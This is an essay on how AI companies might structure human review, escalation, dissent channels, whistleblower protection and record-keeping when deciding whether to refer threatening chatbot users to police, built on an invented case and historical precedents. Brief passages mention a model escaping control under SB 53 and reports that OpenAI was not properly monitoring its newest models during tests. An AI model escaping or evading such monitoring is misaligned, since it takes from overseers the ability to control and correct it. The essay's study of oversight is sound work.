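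The figures for three reviewers are too optimistic if the reviewers all see the same incomplete evidence. Suppose they read only a ticket, like the one that left out Colin's question about the night shift, and that in one true case out of ten the ticket omits the decisive detail and all three reject the warning. In the rest, each passes about 89 per cent, so each still passes 80 per cent overall. If any one of them can refer a case, the team catches 90 per cent of the attackers instead of 99 per cent. Hiring a hundred more reviewers wouldn't raise the figure above 90 per cent, because they would all read the same ticket.

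If every mistake had a cause that all three reviewers shared, three reviewers would be no better than one. They would pass 80 per cent of true warnings and 5 per cent of false ones whether the company required one vote or three. For example, three reviewers who share a bias against angry young men might agree to send the police to a harmless teenager.

In both American cases, the second opinion was hardly independent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that Ham and two other senior managers had all relied on the same specialist. He knew about the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles but was not an expert on the material at the front edge of the wing, which the foam may have hit. In the Hasan case, the Washington supervisor asked the investigator whether he had checked all the FBI's databases. He said he had, and the supervisor approved his conclusion the same day.

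Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, pointed out that an organisation would have to combine an infinite number of unreliable people, at infinite cost, to become completely reliable. A company would gain more by having two people read the original messages separately and write down their views before they talk. It should also watch for reviewers who read a case less carefully because they know that two colleagues will read it too.

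### Dividing the authority at an AI company

Suppose a company sends worrying cases from a frontline reviewer to a supervisor, and then to an officer who decides whether to refer them to the police. Any of the three can stop a case. If each is as accurate as the reviewers in the table and their mistakes are independent, the police hear about 51 per cent of the real attackers.

The simplest change is to let any reviewer escalate directly to the officer. The supervisor can add a comment but can't block the case, which raises the share of attackers referred from 51 to 64 per cent. However, the officer would have to read about 508 cases from the same set of accounts instead of 31. A manager who dislikes the rule could undermine it without forbidding escalation, by rating reviewers on how many of their escalations lead to a referral. Only 8 of the 508 cases would involve real attackers, so reviewers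 would soon learn not to escalate.

Naming one officer to decide each case would have removed the confusion over Hasan. If the officer does nothing, everyone knows whose job it was. But the officer's blind spots become the company's, and people who decide such cases all day get tired. The officer could also avoid a decision by repeatedly asking for more information. Or an executive could make the decision in a phone call and leave the officer to sign it. To discourage this, the company could require anyone who overrules the officer to take over responsibility for the case.

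If an officer can refer a user alone but needs a colleague's agreement to decline a reviewer's recommendation, and the colleague can also refer, the share of attackers referred rises from 64 to 77 per cent. Among the 10,010 accounts, this adds about one attacker and 24 harmless users, so about 5 per cent of the extra referrals involve attackers, a share even Luis would accept. The colleague would have to read about 477 cases, which would take two full working weeks at ten minutes each.

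A tired officer may refer a doubtful case just because referring takes one signature and declining takes two, so the company should require as much explanation for referring a case as for declining it. People could also get round the two-signature rule by calling a declined case something else, such as "monitoring" or "pending", or by choosing a colleague who signs everything. To prevent this, any outcome other than a referral should need a second signature, and a rota can decide who gives it.

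Communications and policy staff should be able to advise on a referral but not veto it. People whose job is to protect a company's image have a reason to avoid a referral that might embarrass it, and they may also want one that would make it look responsible. According to OPB, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that Sam Altman and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, approve decisions about referrals, though the company denies that Lehane was involved in the Tumbler Ridge decision.

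The officer should still consult a policy specialist before sending anyone's name to a country's police. The specialist may know that the police there torture suspects or use reports of violence to pursue the government's critics. An officer who is free to ignore this advice could do terrible harm, so a company operating in such countries might give a veto over referrals to a human rights lawyer who has no responsibility for its image or sales.

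An adviser can also have an informal veto, because the officer is unlikely to overrule someone who sets the team's budget or decides on promotions. NASA's safety offices had this problem with funding. An adviser can cause delay by answering slowly, so advice should have a time limit, after which the officer decides without it.

A deadline that sends undecided cases to someone more senior would have moved the Hasan lead up well before May. It also prevents a company from declining a case by ignoring it. But senior staff may get too many cases, or worry more about the company's image than the officer did. A short deadline can also lead to careless decisions. The Washington investigator met the FBI's informal ninety-day limit by starting on the last day. A separate, earlier deadline for reading the case would help prevent such delays. Because people can reset a deadline by asking a question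 or transferring the case, it should run from when the case is flagged, without pauses or resets.

A company can adopt all of these rules together, but it should name an officer first. Without one, reviewers have nobody to escalate to and advisers have nobody to advise. The deadline for moving a case up also works badly if no officer had the case to begin with.

### An urgent case at night

In August, Anthropic took from a Friday afternoon until the following Tuesday morning to tell San Francisco police about a man who said he had bought a rifle. It is unclear from public accounts whether nobody was on call that weekend or someone was and hesitated. Either way, a company whose product is available around the clock needs people who can make a referral at any time.

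Suppose that at 1:50 a.m. on a Saturday, Colin writes that he is parked opposite the warehouse with his rifle and that the shift ends at 2:30. The software flags the message as urgent and phones the frontline reviewer on duty. Three other people are on call at home: a referral officer, a deputy and an executive who doesn't work in communications or policy. Any of the three can call the police without asking the others. Two of them must decline to refer the case before it can be closed.

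| Deadline | Who must act | What this person can do | If the person misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:53 | Frontline reviewer | Escalate the case, but not close it | The software phones the officer directly |
| 2:00 | Referral officer | Refer, or vote to decline | The deputy gets the case |
| 2:05 | Deputy | Refer, or vote to decline | The executive gets the case |
| 2:10 | Executive, if there are not yet two refusals | Refer, or vote to decline | The frontline reviewer phones the police |

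In most cases this clear, the officer would probably phone the police by 1:58, and the deputy and the executive would have nothing more to do. The later rows apply when someone misses a call. If nobody answers, the police still hear about Colin twenty minutes before the shift ends.

The last step gives a frontline reviewer unusual power, and a company should allow it only when someone could die if the reviewer waited until morning. In an ordinary case, a missed deadline should move the decision to someone more senior and never automatically trigger a call to the police. Someone could abuse the night rule by typing threats under an enemy's name to send armed officers to that person's home. The caller should therefore tell the police that the company has only read some messages and can't confirm who wrote them or whether the rifle exists.

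The company's lawyers should decide in advance what information staff may disclose in an emergency, because twenty minutes is too short to debate privacy law. The reviewer also needs a ready list of police numbers by region. After the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI reportedly had to ask the province for an RCMP contact. If Colin hasn't named the town, his internet address may give only a rough location, which may be wrong.

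Keeping one frontline reviewer on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees before counting cover for holidays and illness. Reviewers on call at home cost less, but they may make worse decisions when they have just woken up. A small company might have to share a night service with others, which would mean letting outsiders read its users' messages.

A rota with no gaps can still fail at night. The company should send realistic test cases at night without warning, with the call to the police disabled, and measure how long each person takes to answer and decide. The tests should include some harmless cases, because a team that expects every night call to involve a real attacker will learn to refer everyone.

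## Channels for dissent

Suppose Marta, the reviewer who gave Colin a 1 in 20 chance of attacking his former supervisor, recommends calling the police. The referral officer refuses, and so does the colleague whose agreement the officer needs. That would normally end the case, but Marta still thinks they are wrong.

An employee whose manager has overruled her could drop the matter, resign, phone the police without permission or talk to a journalist. A dissent channel would give her a better option, a protected way to take the disagreement to someone other than that manager. Government agencies have run such channels for decades, with mixed results.

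### Four official channels

| | Who may use it | Who answers | How fast | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US State Department's Dissent Channel | American employees of the department | The Policy Planning Staff, which also shows the message to the secretary of state | Acknowledgement in two working days, a full reply normally in 30 to 60 | A ban on reprisals |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission's differing professional opinions | Employees and contractors | The head of the relevant office, advised by a three-person panel | A target of about four months, then an appeal | A ban on retaliation, and a say in who sits on the panel |
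| NASA's formal dissent | Members of a project team | The next manager up, and if necessary the head of NASA | No fixed limit, but before NASA carries out the decision if possible | A ban on "suppression or retribution" |
| Israeli military intelligence's devil's advocate unit | The unit's own officers | Nobody has a published duty to answer | No published limit | Disagreeing is the unit's job |

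The State Department set up its dissent channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. It covers disagreements about foreign policy, and diplomats usually send only a handful of messages a year. One of the first came from the consulate in Dhaka, where staff protested American silence about Pakistani massacres in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon kept supporting Pakistan, and the department recalled Archer Blood, the consul general who had forwarded the protest.

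The channel's best-known warning of an approaching disaster came from Kabul, where 23 embassy staff wrote in a cable on 13 July 2021 that the Taliban were advancing fast and that Afghan forces could collapse after American troops left. They urged the department to start evacuation flights by 1 August, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Kabul fell on 15 August, 23 working days after the cable and a week before the shorter normal deadline for a full reply. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, told Congress that he had read and answered the cable, and that it had not predicted a collapse before the Americans left. The warning therefore reached the top quickly, but it is harder to say whether it changed much, because the government announced an evacuation programme the day after the staff sent it and must already have been planning one.

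The ban on reprisals works only if senior leaders respect it. In 2017 about a thousand diplomats signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban. His spokesman said they should "either get with the program or they can go".

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear power plants, has a slower and more thorough system. An employee who can't informally settle a technical disagreement files a written opinion. The NRC then appoints a panel of people who did not work on the disputed decision, including one from a list the employee supplies. The panel interviews the employee, agrees with them on a statement of their concerns, and reports to a senior manager, who decides.

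Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the system in 2013 to argue that the plant should stop operating until its owner had shown that it could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults nearby. The panel disagreed, and the NRC rejected his appeal more than a year after he filed. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, raised concerns in 1991 about cracked tubes in steam generators. In 2001, an expert advisory committee found that some of his concerns had merit, and the NRC then did further work on the problem. A 2018 internal study reported that some employees who had used the NRC's channels for disagreement believed that managers had punished them for it.

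NASA strengthened its dissent process after the loss of Columbia. A team member can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or formally dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on and each side's position and recommendation. They then take it to the next level of management. This makes it much harder for a manager to weaken the engineer's case before senior managers see it. If time is short, both sides can present the dispute orally and write it up later.

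In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, openly overruled them and gave his reasons. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely. However, both men were among the most senior people at NASA, so the case doesn't show that a junior engineer would have had the same hearing.

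In the Israeli unit, by contrast, disagreeing is the officers' job. Military intelligence created the unit after the 1973 war. Its Aramaic name, *Ipcha Mistabra*, means roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division, wrote in 2007 that the unit's experienced officers criticised the division's work and wrote papers arguing the opposite case. The papers went straight to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers, so a superior like Siman-Tov's could not block them.

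According to Israeli press reports, the head of the unit sent several warnings in the weeks before 7 October 2023 that a confrontation could be close and that Hamas might not be deterred, but his superiors did not change their view. The reported warnings gave no date and did not describe an invasion on the scale of the one that followed, so they were less specific than the Unit 8200 analyst's email that July. Still, the unit seems to have done what its founders wanted, and the army was surprised anyway.

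### A critic by appointment

Part of the explanation may be that everyone knew the unit's officers were supposed to disagree. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether an assigned critic works as well as a sincere one.

In an experiment published in 2001, small groups discussed a problem while one member argued for a minority position. In some groups this person sincerely held the view. In others, the experimenters openly asked the person to play devil's advocate, and the group was told that the advocate agreed with the position, told that the advocate did not, or told nothing about the advocate's view. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with nearly 50 per cent more solutions than groups with a devil's advocate, and their solutions tended to be better. Even advocates who believed the argument did worse than sincere dissenters when the group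 knew the role had been assigned.

In a second study that year, Nemeth and colleagues looked at what people thought after hearing each kind of critic. The devil's advocate led people to think of more support for the view they already held. They may have felt they had considered the other side.

These were short discussions among people with little at stake. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments was more favorable to devil's advocates, finding that they led to better decisions than relying on an expert's advice alone. Together, these findings suggest that an assigned critic is better than none but a poor substitute for someone who sincerely disagrees. An AI company could ask a colleague to argue for referring Colin, but the officer should hear from Marta first, since she believes he should be referred and has read the conversations from all nine evenings.

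### Why people keep quiet

A channel for dissent helps only if people like Marta use it. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees in various industries, and 85 per cent recalled feeling unable to raise an important concern with a boss at least once. The most common reason was fear that others would see them as negative or as troublemakers. Many also feared damaging a relationship or thought that speaking up would achieve nothing, while fewer cited fear of outright punishment.

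Drawing on earlier studies and new data, Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan (2021) found that people's sense of safety was more closely related to whether they held back concerns, while their belief that they could influence anything was more closely related to how often they spoke up. A channel for dissent needs to address both, so a ban on retaliation may persuade Marta that an appeal won't hurt her, but she still has little reason to make one if no appeal has ever succeeded.

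People also keep quiet when they think someone else will speak. Insiya Hussain and colleagues (2019) found, in a large company and in experiments, that employees were less likely to raise a problem with a manager when they believed their co-workers knew about it too. About a dozen people at OpenAI discussed Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. Some reportedly urged management to call the police, but in a group that size each person can easily assume that a colleague will take the matter further.

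Most of this research relies on people's memories or self-reports, so the percentages shouldn't be taken too literally. The findings do fit the Hasan case, in which the San Diego agent avoided an awkward phone call despite facing no threat of dismissal.

### What AI companies offer

OpenAI published its main document, the Raising Concerns Policy, in October 2024. Staff can report suspected breaches of the law or company policy to a manager, to the legal or human resources department, or anonymously to a hotline. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the hotline already existed in June 2024, when the company mentioned it in reply to an open letter from current and former staff. The policy bans retaliation and says that employees may go to government agencies.

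Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models, lets staff anonymously report possible breaches to the executive responsible for the policy. Reports about that executive can go to the board. The policy also commits Anthropic not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Google DeepMind's staff are covered by Google's general code of conduct, which directs them to raise concerns with a manager, human resources or a helpline and prohibits retaliation.

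All three companies have mainly built ways to report that someone broke a rule. Marta's complaint is different because the referral officer may have followed every rule and still misjudged Colin, or the rule itself may be bad. OpenAI says that its staff applied the referral threshold correctly in June 2025. If so, an employee who phoned the hotline would have had no breach to report. None of these documents entitles a reviewer to a new decision on a user within hours.

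### Would the law protect Marta?

The law has a similar gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American statute protecting people who raise concerns at the biggest AI developers. It protects "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* limits that term to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model that escapes control and injures someone. This probably excludes a reviewer who reads users' threats.

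Even if Marta counted as a covered employee, Colin wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk. That requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident, a threshold that even the Tumbler Ridge attack didn't meet. The law also covers only certain causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that commits crimes with no meaningful human supervision. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law excludes crimes that a human directs a model to commit, at any scale. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blamed late amendments for narrowing who is eligible.

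California's older, general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, either to the authorities or to someone in the company with the power to fix it, but declining to refer Colin breaks no statute. Even if the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs persuade a court that AI companies have a duty to warn, the law might still not protect Marta, because it refers to statutes, rules and regulations, and this duty would come from a judge. Neither California law covers contractors, according to LawAI, and many companies outsource this kind of reviewing. New York's law would protect her better, since it covers warnings about serious danger to even one person.

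SB 53 requires the largest developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explained that the company must send monthly updates to the employee who made a report and tell its officers and directors about the reports at least every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses. That pace is reasonable for a complaint about how a company manages risk but useless for a warning that someone may act this weekend. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, though an employee can also sue.

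The EU's AI Act extends the EU whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, and companies must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and respond within three months. But the AI Act does not require a company to report a user like Colin. Marta would have a better argument under the Digital Services Act's duty to report threats to life, if that duty covers private chats. It is uncertain, though, whether the directive protects someone who reports a breach of that duty.

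The pending federal proposals would help her most. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect staff who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security, public safety or health, even if nobody had broken a law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls it the strongest of the current proposals. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which would also cover contractors. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has a whistleblower section.

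Marta's lawyer could argue that there is a danger to public safety because Colin is using an AI system to work out when his victim will be alone. The company could reply that the danger comes from Colin and that the public isn't at risk. Congress could settle this by stating that a credible threat to one identifiable person counts as a danger to public safety.

The law, however broad, mostly helps people after someone has punished them. Marta can use it to get compensation for losing her job, but not to make anyone take another look at Colin tonight.

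### The OpenAI departures

Whether staff use a channel also depends on what they see happening to colleagues. In October 2026, OpenAI's staff saw a prominent resignation and three dismissals within a few days.

David Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He announced his resignation on 3 October in an essay in *The Atlantic*, arguing that the company's culture was broken and that it should work more like a nuclear plant or a busy airport. He wrote that perhaps he should have stayed and fought, but that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) included that remark and OpenAI's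 reply that it was strengthening its safeguards and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

In the passages the press quoted, Robinson described people who had no time to dissent, a problem that a hotline doesn't fix. He did not say in those passages that anyone had silenced him.

The dismissals are more disputed. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the intrusion.

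Korbak says OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety groups. Wang says OpenAI told her it was because she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had once given her access for recruiting, she had asked for it to be removed, and she reported the mistake within minutes. All three deny sharing confidential information improperly. In an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October, they warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

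OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired repeatedly broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company gave to reporters, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had violated or how it protects staff who raise concerns.

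Later that month, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found auto-deleting Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the representatives' letter also cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face intrusion, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

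Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people in the industry use them out of habit. A company has to be able to dismiss staff who mishandle secrets, even if they have criticised it. OpenAI has not published enough for an outsider to tell whether it dismissed the researchers for mishandling secrets or used the rules as a pretext. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, takes the researchers' side and points out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that included a promise to work with outside evaluators. The timing looks bad, but it is weak evidence of motive.

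The dismissals affect other staff in much the same way whoever is right, because employees who don't know what the three dismissed employees did wrong can't tell what is safe to do. An independent person could review the evidence and say publicly whether dissent played any part in the dismissals, without revealing the secrets involved.

The rules on sensitive information are even more of a threat to a frontline reviewer, because the evidence for her warning is a stranger's private messages. If Marta showed Colin's conversation to a friend at a safety group, the company would have a good reason to fire her. She needs to know in advance who she may show it to.

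### An appeal within hours

Marta may have two complaints. One is that the officer misjudged Colin, and she needs an answer before Colin acts. The other is that the company's threshold excludes too many people like him, which will take weeks to examine properly. A single channel would probably handle both at the slower pace, just as the NRC's channel would be too slow for a report of a man with a rifle.

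For the urgent complaint, the company could name an appeal officer who had no part in the refusal, doesn't report to anyone who did, and doesn't work in communications or policy. Marta would phone this person and point to the passages that worry her. The appeal officer would read them, hear briefly from the officer who said no, and decide within four hours, or much sooner if Colin had mentioned a time. If the appeal officer missed the deadline, the appeal would go to someone more senior. NASA's rule for urgent cases, which is to talk first and finish the paperwork afterwards, is a good model.

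Reviewers might appeal every recommendation that is turned down. In the invented set of 10,010 accounts, they recommend referring 8 of the 10 attackers and 500 harmless users. After the officer and the colleague have both looked, about 451 of these cases remain unreferred, including on average 0.32 attackers (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 10). To catch one more attacker, an appeal officer as accurate as the others would need to read about four such sets, or some 1,800 cases over 300 hours, and would also send police to about 90 harmless people. Roughly 1.1 per cent of the extra referrals would involve attackers, which only just satisfies Luis.

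Appeals are worth much more when the people who said no all missed the same thing, for example because the ticket left out the night shift. Marta should have to state in a sentence or two what those people missed or got wrong. "They haven't seen evening 6" is a good ground for an appeal. "I feel strongly about this" is weaker, but the company should still allow it, because the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off were right.

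The research on silence suggests going further and making some appeals automatic. If a reviewer such as Marta puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent or more and the officers decline, the case could go straight to the appeal officer. She then wouldn't have to challenge anyone or risk being called a troublemaker. A reviewer could inflate her estimates to get her way, so the company would have to check them against what it later learned about the users.

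Dissent channels can also let people object without affecting decisions. Hannah Gurman, a historian of the State Department's channel, has argued that officials created it partly to contain dissent and keep it out of the newspapers. Managers at an AI company might likewise feel that they had dealt with Marta's warning once she had filed an appeal. The share of appeals that change a decision gives some idea of whether this is happening. If the appeal officer reversed no decisions in a year, reviewers would be right to stop appealing. A low rate alone proves little, because few attackers are left among the cases that reach appeal, so someone from outside should also read a sample of the rejected appeals.

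Each appeal also shows Colin's messages to at least one more person. The company can limit the damage by keeping the appeal inside its secure system and showing the appeal officer only the disputed passages unless more are needed. A reviewer who loses the appeal too and wants to go outside the company is harder to accommodate. The company could name an outside lawyer or former judge, bound by confidentiality, whom any reviewer may contact with a case number and no transcript. That person could then require the company to show the file. This would cost money and add another reader, but Colin's messages would be safer with that person than with a journalist.

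### A complaint about the rule

Marta could make her second complaint, about the threshold, without using Colin's name or messages. She could describe several cases with the identifying details removed and argue that people who are serious about violence often give no date. A panel like the NRC's, with one member of her choosing and none of the people who wrote the threshold, could review the evidence and recommend a change within perhaps 30 days. The responsible executive would have to answer her in writing, and a board committee would see both the recommendation and the answer.

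A month is still a long time for the company to keep applying a bad rule. Until it finishes its review, the panel could ask for a second look at any new case whose outcome depends on the disputed wording. At OpenAI in the summer of 2025, that would have meant rereading accounts that reviewers found alarming but that showed no sign of imminent planning. Van Rootselaar's account would have been among them if anyone had complained about the rule in June.

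Contractors should be able to use both routes. Otherwise, a company that outsources its reviewing can have a dissent channel that excludes the people who read the messages. A contractor also risks more than an employee by using the channel, because the AI company can ask the agency to replace a difficult reviewer without firing anyone. The contract with the agency could require the company to give a reason before removing a reviewer who has appealed in the past six months, and let the outside lawyer check that reason.

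## What must be written down

Suppose Marta appeals the decision on Colin. The appeal officer opens Colin's file and finds a date and the words "no credible risk". The file doesn't show who read evening 6, how likely that person thought an attack was, or whether they believed the short story. The officer has four hours to decide and will spend much of that time finding this out.

A better record would have saved the time and might also have changed the first decision. A manager who has to write down a number and a reason before closing a case may notice that the reason is weak, and two managers who write down their numbers separately may discover that they disagree.

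### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies concluded that a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was taken aback, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

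Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. About twenty experts had worked on the draft and a committee of agency heads had approved it, yet the same sentence had been accepted both by people who expected an attack and by people who didn't. No attack came in 1951, and the wording was too loose for anyone to say whether the estimate had been wrong.

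Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to assign numerical odds to phrases about likelihood. Their first chart had 11 phrases, which they soon decided was more precise than their evidence. The second had five, from "almost certain" (93 per cent, give or take six) to "almost certainly not" (7 per cent, give or take five). Some colleagues liked it and others laughed. Kent called his most serious opponents the "poets", because they wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" that suggest odds without stating them. He conceded that they had one good argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss the precision however hard the writer works. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms.

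The United States now has an official scale. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that is usually called ICD 203, sets seven bands:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
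| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must also distinguish how likely an event is from their confidence in that estimate, which is how much they trust the evidence and reasoning behind it. For example, someone can be highly confident that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. Analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two.

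Under the same directive, analysts must distinguish the information they received from their own assumptions and judgements, acknowledge important contrary evidence, and explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. Where appropriate, they should also name signs that would change their minds. The invented executive summary would have broken the first of these rules, because it presented Colin's short story as a fact rather than as his claim.

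A practitioner who had written and edited thousands of assessments argued in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the scale, because plain words work better and much of the best work goes out in a quick email or phone call. The practitioner called analysts "quite unlikely" to use the scale, and defined that as less than 30 per cent of the time. ICD 203 contains neither that phrase nor that range, which lends some support to Kent's argument.

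Defining probability words in a key at the back of a report doesn't stop readers from misreading them. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) found that people misread the probability words in sentences from international climate reports even when they had the official definitions. Readers did better when the numbers appeared beside the words.

An AI company that copied ICD 203 would have a further problem, because almost all its decisions fall at the bottom of the scale. Marta's 1 in 20 is on the border between "almost no chance" and "very unlikely", and a manager who read either phrase in a file would close the case. Luis would refer a user to the police at about 1 per cent, which the scale calls "almost no chance". Dana would do so at about 0.2 per cent, which is below the lowest value on the scale, and she would have to use the same phrase.

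The company should therefore write the odds as numbers, such as 1 in 20 or 1 in 300, and state the event and the period they cover. "A 5 per cent risk" could mean a punch this week or a murder at any time in Colin's life. If the company writes "a 1 in 20 chance that he seriously injures the supervisor within 12 months", it can later check whether that happened. Nobody can really tell a risk of 1 in 300 from one of 1 in 250, so six or seven round figures would probably be enough.

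### A minister's signature

British officials can formally require the person who overrules them to do so in writing. The most senior official in a government department is usually its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how it spends money. If a minister wants to spend money in a way the accounting officer thinks is irregular, improper, unworkable or poor value, the official must ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction. The official must then carry it out, but the minister is responsible for the decision. A copy goes to the head of the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, and the department normally publishes the direction.

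In 1991 Tim Lankester, the official in charge of overseas aid, objected to spending £234 million on the Pergau dam in Malaysia, which his department's economists considered a bad investment. The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, directed him to go ahead. Auditors and members of Parliament later investigated, and in 1994 the High Court ruled that the aid was unlawful. In 2015 Richard Heaton, the top official at the Cabinet Office, objected to a £3 million grant to a charity called Kids Company. Ministers directed him to pay, and the charity closed within days of getting the money. In 2022 Matthew Rycroft of the Home Office said there wasn't enough evidence that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda would deter others and so justify the cost. Priti Patel, the home secretary, directed him to go ahead. Four people had gone to Rwanda, all voluntarily, by the time a new government cancelled the scheme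 two years later and put its cost at £700 million.

In all three cases the official's objection was sound and the minister went ahead anyway. But these cases are a biased sample and may understate how well the procedure works. If a minister drops a bad idea because an official threatens to ask for a direction, there is no direction to publish, so nobody knows how often this happens. Officials may also hold back from asking. In 2016 the National Audit Office warned that accounting officers seemed to lack the confidence to challenge ministers, partly because doing so could damage their careers. Directions can also become routine. In 2020 officials asked for a series of them over pandemic spending, often because there was no time to work out whether a scheme was good value, and ministers signed.

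The known benefits are therefore modest. A direction shows who made the decision, alerts an auditor at once, and leaves a dated objection that nobody can reword if the decision turns out badly. The public account of OpenAI's decision in June 2025 includes none of the three.

A company could copy the procedure fairly directly. Any executive who overruled the referral officer would sign an order, and someone outside the executive's chain of command, such as a board committee member, would receive a copy the same day. The copy wouldn't need to name Colin. Unlike a British department, the company couldn't publish the order, so the person receiving it would need the power to ask questions.

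### Colin's file

Most refusals won't involve an executive at all. Suppose that Luis is the referral officer on Colin's case and a colleague, Owen, gives the second signature. A full record of their refusal might look like this:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Key passages | Evening 6: Colin asks when the night shift changes over. Evening 8: he mentions that the supervisor walks to his car alone. Evening 9: he asks about buying a rifle. Chatbot's replies attached. |
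| Reviewer's recommendation | Marta: refer to the police. |
| Reviewer's estimate | 1 in 20 that he seriously injures the supervisor within 12 months. |
| Reviewer's confidence | Low. Nobody knows whether he has a gun. |
| Evidence against | He says it's for a short story. He began by asking for help with a complaint letter. He hasn't made an explicit threat. |
| Not checked | The account on the same phone number that the harassment team closed in March. |
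| Criterion applied | Violence standard, version 7: refer at 1 in 100 or more. No date or stated plan needed. |
| Declined by | Luis, who read evenings 6, 8 and 9. His estimate: 1 in 200. |
| Second signature | Owen, who read the ticket and evening 9. His estimate: 1 in 200. |
| Reasons | "Sacked workers often write like this and almost none of them act. The shift question could be research for the story." |
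| Dissent | Marta: "He hasn't written any of the story, and a story doesn't need the warehouse's real shift times." |
| Reopen if | He gets a gun, asks again about the supervisor's movements or opens another account, or if the company lowers the threshold. |
| Next steps | Reread in 7 days. Delete after two years if nothing new happens. |

An appeal officer could find three problems here in a couple of minutes. Owen signed without reading evening 6, so his agreement adds very little. His estimate also matches Luis's, so he may have copied it. Nobody opened the account from March, although it might be the most informative evidence.

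The numbers also show that Marta and Luis are applying the same threshold, but that her estimate is ten times his. They need to find out more about Colin rather than argue about how many innocent people the police may disturb. An hour of an investigator's time might settle the disagreement.

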